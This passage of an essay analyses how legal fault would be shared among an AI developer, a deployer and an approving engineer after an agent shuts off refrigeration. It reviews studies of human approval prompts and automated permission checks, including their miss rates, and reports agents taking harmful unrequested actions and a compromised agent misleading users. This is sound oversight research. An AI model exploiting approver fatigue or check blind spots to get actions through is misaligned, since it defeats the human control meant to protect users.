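Under these factors, several decisions made well before the sixtieth prompt matter in the cold-storage case. The developer's share of fault should rise if it knew that users approved commands out of habit and still designed a prompt that hid the consequence. The deployer's share depends on the permissions and workload it set. The engineer's share depends heavily on whether they understood the command and approved it anyway, or read a cryptic line and guessed.

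Courts are more lenient about tiredness under comparative fault than they were under the last clear chance rule, at least in one area of English law. Steele explains that when an employer has breached a statutory safety duty and a worker is hurt, courts generally do not reduce the worker's damages for ordinary inattention. They regard protecting workers from the effects of tiredness, and even from habitual neglect of safety routines, as part of the employer's job. This rule would not apply directly to the engineer, who is not an injured worker, but the reasoning supports giving the deployer a larger share of the blame if it asked one person to answer sixty prompts in a session.

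Suppose, for illustration, that the engineer was careless and a jury assigns 20% of the responsibility to the developer, 60% to the deployer and 20% to the engineer. If the engineer had instead behaved reasonably, their share would be zero. At the same 1:3 ratio between the two companies, the developer would then bear 25% and the deployer 75%.

### If the customer sues

Since the customer was not careless, the developer, the deployer and the engineer are possible co-defendants for the full $1,000,000.

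Where liability is only several, the developer owes $200,000 and the deployer owes $600,000 for its own fault. The deployer is also vicariously liable for the engineer's $200,000, so the customer can collect $800,000 from it without pursuing the engineer. If the developer is insolvent, the customer loses the remaining $200,000.

Under joint and several liability, the customer could collect the whole sum from the deployer, which could then seek $200,000 from the developer in a state that divides contribution by fault. In a state that divides it equally, the developer might owe a third of the sum, or half if the court counted the employer and its employee as one party. If the storage contract capped the deployer's liability at $200,000, the customer might prefer to collect from the developer. The developer could then owe the other $800,000 despite being only 20% at fault, and would probably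 argue with the deployer over whether the cap also limited contribution.

The developer's obvious defense is that the engineer's approval was a superseding cause. When the victim is blameless, as here, that doctrine can put the whole loss on those who acted later, which people might expect last clear chance to do. The deployer could not use the same defense, because it is liable for the engineer's negligence.

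The developer would probably struggle to show that a careless approval was unforeseeable. Anthropic's figures show that users approve almost every command prompt and that testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands. A developer that knows this and still relies on a prompt looks more like someone lending a car to a drunk driver than the maker of the heated blocks. The developer's defence would be stronger if the screen had read "stop all compressors" and the developer had told engineers in training never to approve that command with goods in storage. An engineer who ignored both would resemble the New York firefighter. If the court accepted the defence and the storage contract had a $200,000 cap, the customer might recover only $200,000 plus whatever the engineer could pay.

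### If the deployer sues

Now suppose the spoiled goods belonged to the cold-storage company itself, and it sues the developer for $1,000,000. The company's own 60% share of the fault as deployer counts against it, and so does the engineer's 20%, for a combined share of 80%. The engineer's share counts because the *Restatement (Third)* attributes an employee's negligence to a plaintiff employer if the employer would have been liable for that negligence as a defendant.

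A defendant has to raise this point. In a New Zealand case that reached the Court of Appeal Wellington (1963), a man sued the Crown over an injury that the Crown and his own agent had both carelessly caused. The Crown sought contribution from the agent instead of pleading that the agent's negligence counted against the man. The parties then had to argue over whether this approach had damaged the Crown's rights against the agent.

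With a combined 80% share of the fault, the deployer recovers $200,000 under pure comparative fault and nothing under a modified rule or contributory negligence. A last clear chance rule does not help, because the deployer would have to show that the developer had the final opportunity to prevent the loss, but the deployer's own engineer had that opportunity. The table shows how much the result depends on the rule and on small changes in the shares.

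| Deployer's combined share | Pure comparative fault | Modified, barred at 50% | Modified, barred above 50% | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $200,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 50% | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 49% | $510,000 | $510,000 | $510,000 | Nothing |

The award here does not depend on how the jury splits the 80% between the company and its engineer. It would be the same if the jury assigned 60% of the fault to the engineer and 20% to the company.

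Suing over a defective product would not avoid the reduction in California, because the state's Supreme Court extended comparative fault to products liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). The contract may matter more than these rules. The British Act, for example, leaves contractual defences and limits on liability in force, so a cap in the developer's licence could reduce the award further.

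### Conflicts between the rules

Comparative fault has not removed every rule that depends on who acted last. Abraham and White argue that American courts treat successive wrongdoers inconsistently and have mostly failed to notice. If a careless driver breaks someone's leg and a careless doctor makes the injury worse, the driver is also liable for the added harm. If the patient makes it worse by ignoring the doctor's advice, most states deny the patient any damages for the added harm. This rule of "avoidable consequences" works like a last clear chance rule applied against plaintiffs.

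The rule could hurt the deployer badly. Suppose the compressors stopped, a temperature alarm sounded, and a manager ignored it while $700,000 worth of stock that could have been saved was left to spoil. In most states the deployer would recover nothing for that stock. Under pure comparative fault, with the same shares, it would recover 20% of the other $300,000, or $60,000. If the stock had belonged to a customer, the manager's failure would not automatically have relieved the developer of liability. That would have depended on whether the failure was foreseeable.

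The customer did nothing wrong, which is a good reason to treat the customer better than the deployer. But that only justifies reducing the deployer's damages, which comparative fault can do without a complete bar. The American Law Institute had endorsed this solution in its work on apportionment, but in 2022 its members voted 36 to 33 against extending it to a new restatement on remedies. Abraham and White found no principle that reconciles the rules. They doubt that applying comparative fault everywhere would help, because states disagree about cut-offs, joint and several liability, and contribution.

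### The trouble with percentages

Nobody can measure whether an engineer is 20% responsible for spoiled food. The *Li* court admitted that assigning a specific figure could become "a matter of perplexity", and that jurors might be tempted to average their guesses. It thought guidelines and detailed questions to the jury would help. These aids may make the reasoning easier to check, but another careful jury could still choose 30%.

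Most cases never reach a jury. Steele cites a British survey in which legal advisers said that about half of settlements had been reduced for possible contributory negligence. Insurers and lawyers usually set those reductions by bargaining over what a court might do. For cyclists without helmets, insurers were applying a standard reduction before the courts had settled the issue, and they paid too little attention to whether a helmet would have prevented the injury. An insurer could similarly come to assign a fixed percentage of fault to a click on "approve", whatever the screen had shown.

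A jury that divides fault by percentage can also still put most of the blame on whoever acted last. Timing is one of the factors, and a recorded click is easier to present to a jury than a permission setting chosen months earlier. In 2025, for instance, a Florida jury assigned the driver about two-thirds of the fault for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The rule would allow a jury to assign 60% of the fault to the engineer.

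Under pure comparative fault, the award on the deployer's claim falls by $10,000 for each percentage point of fault that moves from the developer to the engineer. If the jury set the engineer's share at 35% and the developer's at 5%, the award would fall from $200,000 to $50,000, even though the prompt, the permissions and the workload were the same.

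## What it means to be able to prevent a harm

Whether 35% is too large a share for the engineer depends on how much the engineer could have done to prevent the loss. Practical control over a harm requires more than the authority to refuse an action. A person also needs information about what the action will do, time to consider it, the competence to understand it, a workable alternative to approving it, and the ability to affect the outcome.

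### Authority without control

An approval step guarantees only one item on that list, the authority to refuse. For example, several cold-storage companies could have rules that let the person on duty refuse any command, and their goods could still spoil.

At one company, the engineer knows refrigeration thoroughly and has an hour to decide. The prompt reads "apply profile B". That profile switches off the compressors, but the engineer can't open it to see this. At another company, the prompt describes the command accurately over four pages and mentions the compressors on the third page. Lorries are waiting at a loading door that stays locked until the maintenance ends, and the shift manager wants an answer in fifteen seconds.

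A third company has put a payroll clerk on the night shift. The clerk sees an accurate prompt that reads "raise low-pressure cut-out to 9 bar". A refrigeration engineer would realise that this change will stop the compressors, because they switch off when the pressure drops below the cut-out. The clerk could not work this out from the prompt, however long they studied it.

In another case, an engineer understands exactly what the command will do, but the same session is repairing an ammonia leak in a hall where people are working, and the only way to refuse the command is to abort the session. Another engineer has a safe alternative and refuses, but the software sends the request to a colleague on the next shift, who approves it.

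More of one part of control does not in itself make up for a lack of another. An extra hour is no use to the clerk alone, but it might save the goods if the clerk could phone someone who understands cut-outs. The engineer can also have less authority than the rules suggest, for instance if each refusal lowers the engineer's bonus. Most of these parts of control depend on the developer and the deployer, and very little comes from the person at the screen.

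Military planners faced the same problem with automated weapons and often tried to preserve responsibility by requiring an operator somewhere in the "kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual complaints about that requirement: operators know too little, must decide too quickly, and are swayed by how the machine presents information. Critics therefore began to demand "meaningful" human control.

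### Tracking and tracing

The best-known account of meaningful human control is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of individual responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. The paper extends this theory to machines and the people around them, and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

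The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

A maintenance agent that stops the compressors on schedule, whether the halls are empty or full, fails in a similar way. An approver could fix this by refusing whenever goods are in storage. But an approver who approves everything adds no tracking, because their answer doesn't depend on the goods either.

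The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who can understand its capabilities and possible effects and can also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. "Tracing" comes from the way philosophers treat drunk drivers, who may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash but are responsible because they chose to drink. If someone else had tampered with the brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. (The Privy Council treated Salmond's drunk carter and the railway company's bad brake in much the same way.)

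Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a pilot whose collision-avoidance system leaves no way to do the right thing. The pilot had a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft would allow it, and may be responsible for not checking. But pilots must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may lie with those people or with the designers, who also have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. Similarly, an engineer could reasonably ask, before the first approval prompt, whether the prompts will show what the commands do. If nobody at the company can find out, there is little reason to blame the engineer for not finding out.

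One person must satisfy both halves of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody does, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen if the developer's staff knew that approvers miss most dangerous commands but thought safety was the warehouse's job, while the warehouse's managers took responsibility for the goods but trusted the prompts to protect the goods. Adding an engineer who can click "no" would not satisfy the condition.

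On this account, control doesn't have to be close to the action in time or space. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that a person must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that present-day commanders understand their systems well enough to do without this requirement. They add that designers can change the surroundings instead of the machine. A vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. Blocking an agent from the compressors is a precaution of this kind. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same theory to defend anticipatory oversight, in which people control an agent in advance by setting its limits and the conditions for asking a person.

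Tracking and tracing are better for judging a whole arrangement than for dividing a loss. One suitable person anywhere in the chain can satisfy the tracing condition, and neither condition includes the cost of precautions, which a court has to consider when deciding who was careless. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes both as high-level requirements and notes that nobody had yet worked out general properties that would put them into practice.

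### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a tug's crew in New York harbour adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier, and the row later broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. It sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore the evening before and stayed away for twenty-one hours without an excuse.

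Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, considered separately whether the absent bargee could have prevented the barge's breakaway and its sinking. The bargee might have complained about the lines, but Hand saw no reason to think the crew would have listened. If he had been aboard after the collision, though, he would have found the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. His absence therefore contributed to the sinking but not to the breakaway, and the barge's owner could recover only two-thirds of the damages for the sinking.

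To decide whether the absence was careless, Hand compared three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L.

If a precaution would prevent a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, for example, it is careless to omit it if it costs $300, but not if it costs $3,000. The burden of a precaution includes more than money. The judge remarked that the barge must not be the bargee's prison, and the court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic.

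Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so a precaution is best judged by comparing its cost with how much it reduces the expected loss. Visscher (2008), in *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim*, states the standard economic rule that more care is worth taking until the next unit costs more than it saves.

### The cheapest cost avoider

All three parties in the cold-storage case could fail Hand's test, since each may have skipped a precaution worth taking. The test separates careless parties from careful ones but doesn't rank them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi supplied a ranking in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important on tort theory in fifty years.

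Calabresi thought accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents. As Visscher explains, that total has three components: the harm and the precautions against it, the hardship when a loss falls on someone badly placed to bear it, and the expense of running the legal system. For the purpose of prevention, the loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff argued for a form of strict liability based on this idea, which they contrasted with the Hand formula. Under their approach, a court identifies the party who was best placed to judge beforehand whether a precaution was worth taking and to act on that judgement, and leaves the loss with that party. The court does not make the judgement itself.

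The parts of practical control affect this ranking because a person who lacks any of them needs more time and effort to prevent the harm. The engineer who saw only "apply profile B" might have had to phone the developer and wait an hour for an explanation, then do the same for every other obscure prompt. The clerk might have had to take a course in refrigeration.

Visscher argues that a small child can't reasonably take much care in traffic, so in economic terms a child who runs into the road has hardly made a mistake. Factory workers who repeat a task every day also become less careful, and this may be very hard to prevent. Their employer can rotate them between duties or fit a device that makes the dangerous movement impossible. Even when a worker was careless, the employer may have been able to prevent the accident more easily than the worker could. Visscher treats people who could easily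 be careful but choose not to be as a separate problem, because they have less reason to improve if others must always make up for them.

### When one party acts after the other

The cheapest avoider can change in the middle of an accident. Visscher gives the example of a driver who parks and opens the car door. It is easier for that driver to look in the mirror than for everyone else to keep away from parked cars. Once the door is open, though, an approaching driver may be able to avoid hitting it by steering slightly to the side. A good rule has to give the approaching driver a reason to swerve without giving the parked driver a reason to stop checking the mirror.

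Shavell (1982), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, assumes that the second party responds to what the first has done and that the first party takes this into account. Liability rules then lead both parties to behave properly, provided that the rules lead the second party to take proper care if and only if the first party did.

The "only if" gives the donkey's owner in *Davies v. Mann* a reason to be careful, though it looks perverse to want the wagon driver to slow down only when the owner has been careful. If the driver must pay whenever he could have stopped, he will stop, and an owner who foresees this can save himself the trouble of keeping the donkey off the road. If the driver owes nothing to a careless owner, a selfish driver won't stop, so an owner who foresees this will keep the donkey in a field. In the model, this threat prevents all donkey deaths.

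Owners sometimes forget to shut the gate, and Shavell found that the result may not hold in an extension of the model. According to *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame* (Friedman, 2018), Shavell considered both care that people fully control and care that varies by chance. When the first party lapses by accident, everyone is better off if the second party steps in. But a rule that requires the second party to step in every time also protects first parties who were careless on purpose.

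Friedman uses a pedestrian and a driver to show how such a rule can discourage care. Slowing down costs the driver $50. It would cut the expected harm from $80 to $40 if the pedestrian is careful, and from $120 to $60 if she takes only moderate care. Under last clear chance, the driver therefore has to slow down only for the moderately careful pedestrian, because only then does slowing down prevent more than $50 of expected harm. The pedestrian does better by taking less care, since her expected uncompensated loss falls from $80 to $60, but the combined cost of accidents and slowing down rises from $80 to $110.

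In 1981, the economist Donald Wittman proposed a remedy he called marginal cost liability. As Visscher describes it, a careless first party pays for the extra care the second party must take, and also bears any loss that occurs despite that care. A second party who doesn't take the extra care pays for the accident. Wittman used a Canadian case in which a driver negligently left a truck standing on a highway and another driver ran into it. The court held the second driver liable because he had the last clear chance. A Lithuanian court, in a case about an unlit combine harvester in the road, put the whole loss on the person who had left it there. Under Wittman's rule, the second driver in the Canadian case would still have had every reason to brake, but if he had done so, the truck's owner would have owed him for the extra care.

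Friedman calls this elegant but impractical, because strangers would owe each other money every time one of them had to slow down. Tort law also awards nothing when no accident happens. Wittman thought that fines for offences such as speeding could partly serve the same purpose. The idea is easier to apply between businesses with a contract. If a customer ignored a request to move its goods before maintenance, the warehouse could bill the customer for extra supervision and remain liable for the goods if it didn't supervise them.

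What each party knew may matter more than the order in which they acted. *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability* (Cirace, 1992) compares two models. In the last clear chance model, the second party knows that the first has been careless, which gives the first an advantage because it can leave the problem to the second. In the "foreseeable negligence" model, the first party can foresee that the second may be careless and is at a disadvantage because it has to allow for that. The cold-storage case usually resembles the second model. An engineer looking at a prompt may not know that the company set the agent's permissions carelessly, but the company and the developer can easily foresee careless approvals.

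### A thousand commands

Suppose an agent at the cold-storage company proposes 1,000 actions. Five are dangerous and would each cause $100,000 of harm. If nobody checks the actions, the expected loss is $500,000, or $500 per action. The company could use a human reviewer, an automated check, or a permission limit that stops the agent from issuing that kind of command. The sums are invented, but the detection rates of 13.6% for people and 89% for an automated check come from an experiment Anthropic ran with paid testers.

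| Precaution | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 |
| Reviewer who catches 13.6% | $68,000 | $432,000 |
| Automated check that catches 89% | $445,000 | $55,000 |
| Permission limit costing $20,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

The reviewer is worth having if there is no other protection. At thirty seconds per prompt and $60 an hour, reviewing all 1,000 actions costs about $500 and prevents $68,000 of expected loss. Once the automated check is running, the reviewer prevents only about $7,480 beyond what the check does, or less if people and software tend to miss the same commands. With the limit in place, the reviewer prevents none of this loss.

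The limit passes Hand's test easily, and it would still be worth buying on top of the automated check, since it would remove the last $55,000 of expected loss for $20,000. Its cost has to include the useful work that it blocks, however. If engineers sometimes need the agent to stop a compressor, and doing it by hand costs the company another $40,000, the limit costs $60,000 in all and the automated check is better on its own. (The check may be nearly free to buy. Anthropic no longer charges users on several of its plans for the extra computing, though a check that wrongly blocks safe commands also costs time.)

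Suppose that only the engineer has to pay when an approved command does harm. The company can then spend $500 on an approval step and remove its whole $500,000 risk, although the step prevents only $68,000 of the loss. Spending $20,000 on the limit would prevent another $432,000 of loss but save the company nothing. If the company cares only about its own costs, it will buy only the approval step. The engineer has a strong reason to want the limit but no power to impose it, and can only read more slowly or refuse more often. Few engineers could pay $432,000, so customers would bear most of the loss.

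Under vicarious liability, the company must pay for whatever the engineer negligently approves. If a court would find all of the engineer's approvals negligent, the company bears the $432,000 itself and saves $412,000 by buying the limit. But the company isn't vicariously liable for any command that a reasonable engineer would also have approved. The limit still pays for itself if the company expects to bear more than about 5% of the remaining loss, or about 36% if the automated check is already in place. With the check in place, a company that expected to bear a quarter of the remaining loss would therefore leave out a limit that was worth having. Holding the company liable for its own carelessness in setting the permissions, whether or not the engineer did anything wrong, would help to correct this.

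### Hindsight, shared ability and hidden costs

All these calculations look easier after an accident. Once the goods have spoiled, the sixtieth prompt stands out from the other fifty-nine, and people can forget that 995 of every 1,000 commands were safe. In principle, Hand's formula avoids this hindsight bias because P is the probability of the accident as judged before it happens. As Visscher notes, lawyers traditionally decide who should bear a loss that has already happened, whereas economists look at the incentives people had beforehand.

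Hindsight can be unfair to the company as well as to the engineer, because after the loss everyone knows which permission the company should have removed. If there had been 200 equally suspicious classes of command, blocking them all at $20,000 each would have cost $4 million to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. It is fairer to judge the company against the list of dangerous commands that a careful company could have written in advance. For a refrigerated warehouse, switching off the refrigeration would be near the top of that list.

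Sometimes several parties could have prevented the harm at similar cost, so naming one as the cheapest avoider would be arbitrary. Suppose the developer could build a suitable limit into its product for $60,000 and supply it to a hundred companies. That comes to $600 per company, compared with $20,000 for each company to write its own. But the company knows which commands stop the compressors in its warehouse and the developer doesn't, so they may need to work together. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, find that dividing a loss may be the best rule when the parties are similarly able to avoid it.

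Friedman would begin with equal shares and adjust them according to how much each party's conduct raised the risk. If a driver doubles the chance of an accident by talking on a phone, a careful pedestrian's share falls from 50% to 25%. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* examines the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much harm one party's negligence adds when none, some or all of the others are negligent too. If any one of three precautions would have saved the $1,000,000 of goods, a party's negligence adds nothing unless the other two are also negligent, in which case it adds the full amount. The average is a third of the loss, or about $333,000 for each party. The formula therefore gives no special weight to acting last, but it also does not distinguish a party who could have acted for $600 from one who would have needed $20,000.

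According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo objects to the whole exercise because he thinks courts can't reliably determine what was foreseeable or who could have avoided a harm more cheaply. He thinks strict liability would at least be predictable. His objection is weaker when the differences between the options are large. In the example, the limit could cost ten times as much and still be far better value than the human reviewer, so a judge could rank them without exact figures. The limit and the automated check are much closer in value, and a modest error would reverse their order.

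Courts may also misjudge how much care someone took. Friedman describes drivers who must keep to 65 miles per hour under a court that can measure speed only to within five. They may drive at 60 to be safe, even if the lost time outweighs the benefit of fewer accidents. If the court's estimate has nothing to do with how people drive, drivers have too little reason to be careful. A log can show how long an engineer left a prompt on the screen but not whether the engineer read it. If courts treated a quick click as careless, engineers could protect themselves by waiting thirty seconds before approving, without making the goods any safer.

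## How often approvers stop dangerous AI actions

The calculation for the cold-storage company assumed that a human reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands. That figure comes from one experiment, run by a company with a product to promote. Other studies have found rates from below 10% to above 70%, depending partly on what the approvers could see and how many of the requests were bad.

### The planted command

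Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment built for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

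The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Of the 116 commands the check missed, testers refused only six, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. This makes a human reviewer less useful as a backup to the check. In the cold-storage example, adding a reviewer to the check would prevent about $2,850 of additional expected loss, rather than the $7,480 estimated by assuming that the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the check's.

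Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The cold-storage engineer was answering a sixtieth prompt. If the engineer was like these testers, about nineteen in twenty people in the same position would have approved even a plainly dangerous command. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, which could explain some of the decline.

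Testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Shorter sessions might have brought the refusal rate back to 17%, but probably not much higher.

The setting makes these numbers hard to apply to ordinary work. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and some may have thought a destructive command in a test environment didn't matter. An engineer managing a warehouse of real goods might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

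The day after Anthropic published the results, the programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not produce safe behaviour. He noted that the check missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads.

Anthropic had reported that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped in real use and wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested that version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, largely because the check did not monitor file edits. The 89% figure applies to clearly dangerous commands, so it may not hold for something like restarting a service with a cryptic name.

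### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Many may well be clicking by reflex, as Anthropic infers from that rate, but the rate can't show whether they are.

Suppose again that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which five are dangerous. An approver who refused only those five would approve 99.5% of the actions, and someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. A user with a 97% approval rate has refused 30 actions. Those 30 might include all five dangerous ones and 25 harmless ones that the user didn't want, or they might all be harmless, with all five dangerous actions approved. The planted command is better evidence than the usage figures because distinguishing these cases requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

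The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users will push back when a question seems worth their attention. But users can reject a plan because it is slow, untidy or aimed at the wrong problem, so the rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

The approval rate also leaves out decisions that people have stopped making. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue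 rather than preference. A product that stops asking after repeated approvals could therefore remove prompts the user still wants.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model rated how severe the harm in each session was, with deleting rows from a production database at 7 out of 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

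Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work, and they show that serious harm gets past human approvers in practice. They can't show that manual approval caused the difference, because users choose their mode, and careful users may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. The same percentages would then give 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Without the real session counts, nobody can calculate the risk of an ordinary session from the two percentages.

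### Automation bias and fading attention

People who check a machine's work are prone to two well-known weaknesses, automation bias and vigilance decline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can affect even the first decision of the day. Vigilance decline is a loss of attention over time, especially when what people are watching for seldom appears. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report when its hand made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Approval fatigue resembles vigilance decline, but the approver also has to keep responding to requests.

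The problem gets worse as machines improve. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when something fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents, that automation leaves people least prepared for the situations where oversight matters most, which are rare events and those that need deep skill.

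Some evidence suggests that reviewers' attention fades in ordinary software work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier period to 36.8% in the later one. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

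However, the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. They think habituation is the better explanation because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. This evidence isn't decisive, since better code also needs fewer comments.

In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent defect", which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent, and they knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at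 four or five out of five.

Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no comparable effect in a much larger experiment. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Whether participants first saw three correct figures or three wrong ones made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Ten figures is a short session, though, so this result is only weak evidence about how people judge figures after the first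 fifty.

### What the approver can see

Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the prompt shows the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that it breaks the user's instruction.

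To see what would help, they gave 80 unpaid volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
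| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this arrangement, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. When violations depended on a link across several earlier steps, volunteers approved seven of thirty unsafe requests with either display.

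Volunteers in this study who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They did so even though half of all requests were unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay suspicious. An approver who sees one dangerous command in a long session doesn't have that regular reminder of the risk.

An approval prompt can show the exact command without making its effect clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links uninformative prompts to 31 of its reports. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. Adding more text doesn't always help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant believed an agent's log that said it had added three items to a food order, but the cart held only two. The researchers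 then built a clearer display and tested it on twelve people. These participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

The task is harder still when the agent's account is misleading. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks from nine scenarios with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

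### When approval works

Approvers do better than this in some studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Seven of its eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action one by one blocked 59.6% of these. Only 20.6% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 88.2% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. The airport call was also outside the task, but few people would consider it dangerous, so the overall rate probably understates how often they stopped actions they would have regretted.

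In this study, cutting the number of prompts was not enough by itself to make people stricter. One group answered ten prompts instead of eighteen because an AI model allowed the routine actions, and blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me first", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action individually. Participants spent only about two minutes in total on permission decisions, so the study can't show whether fewer prompts help someone who would otherwise face sixty. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites another comparison with a similar result, in which the choice of oversight strategy affected how many problematic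 actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them.

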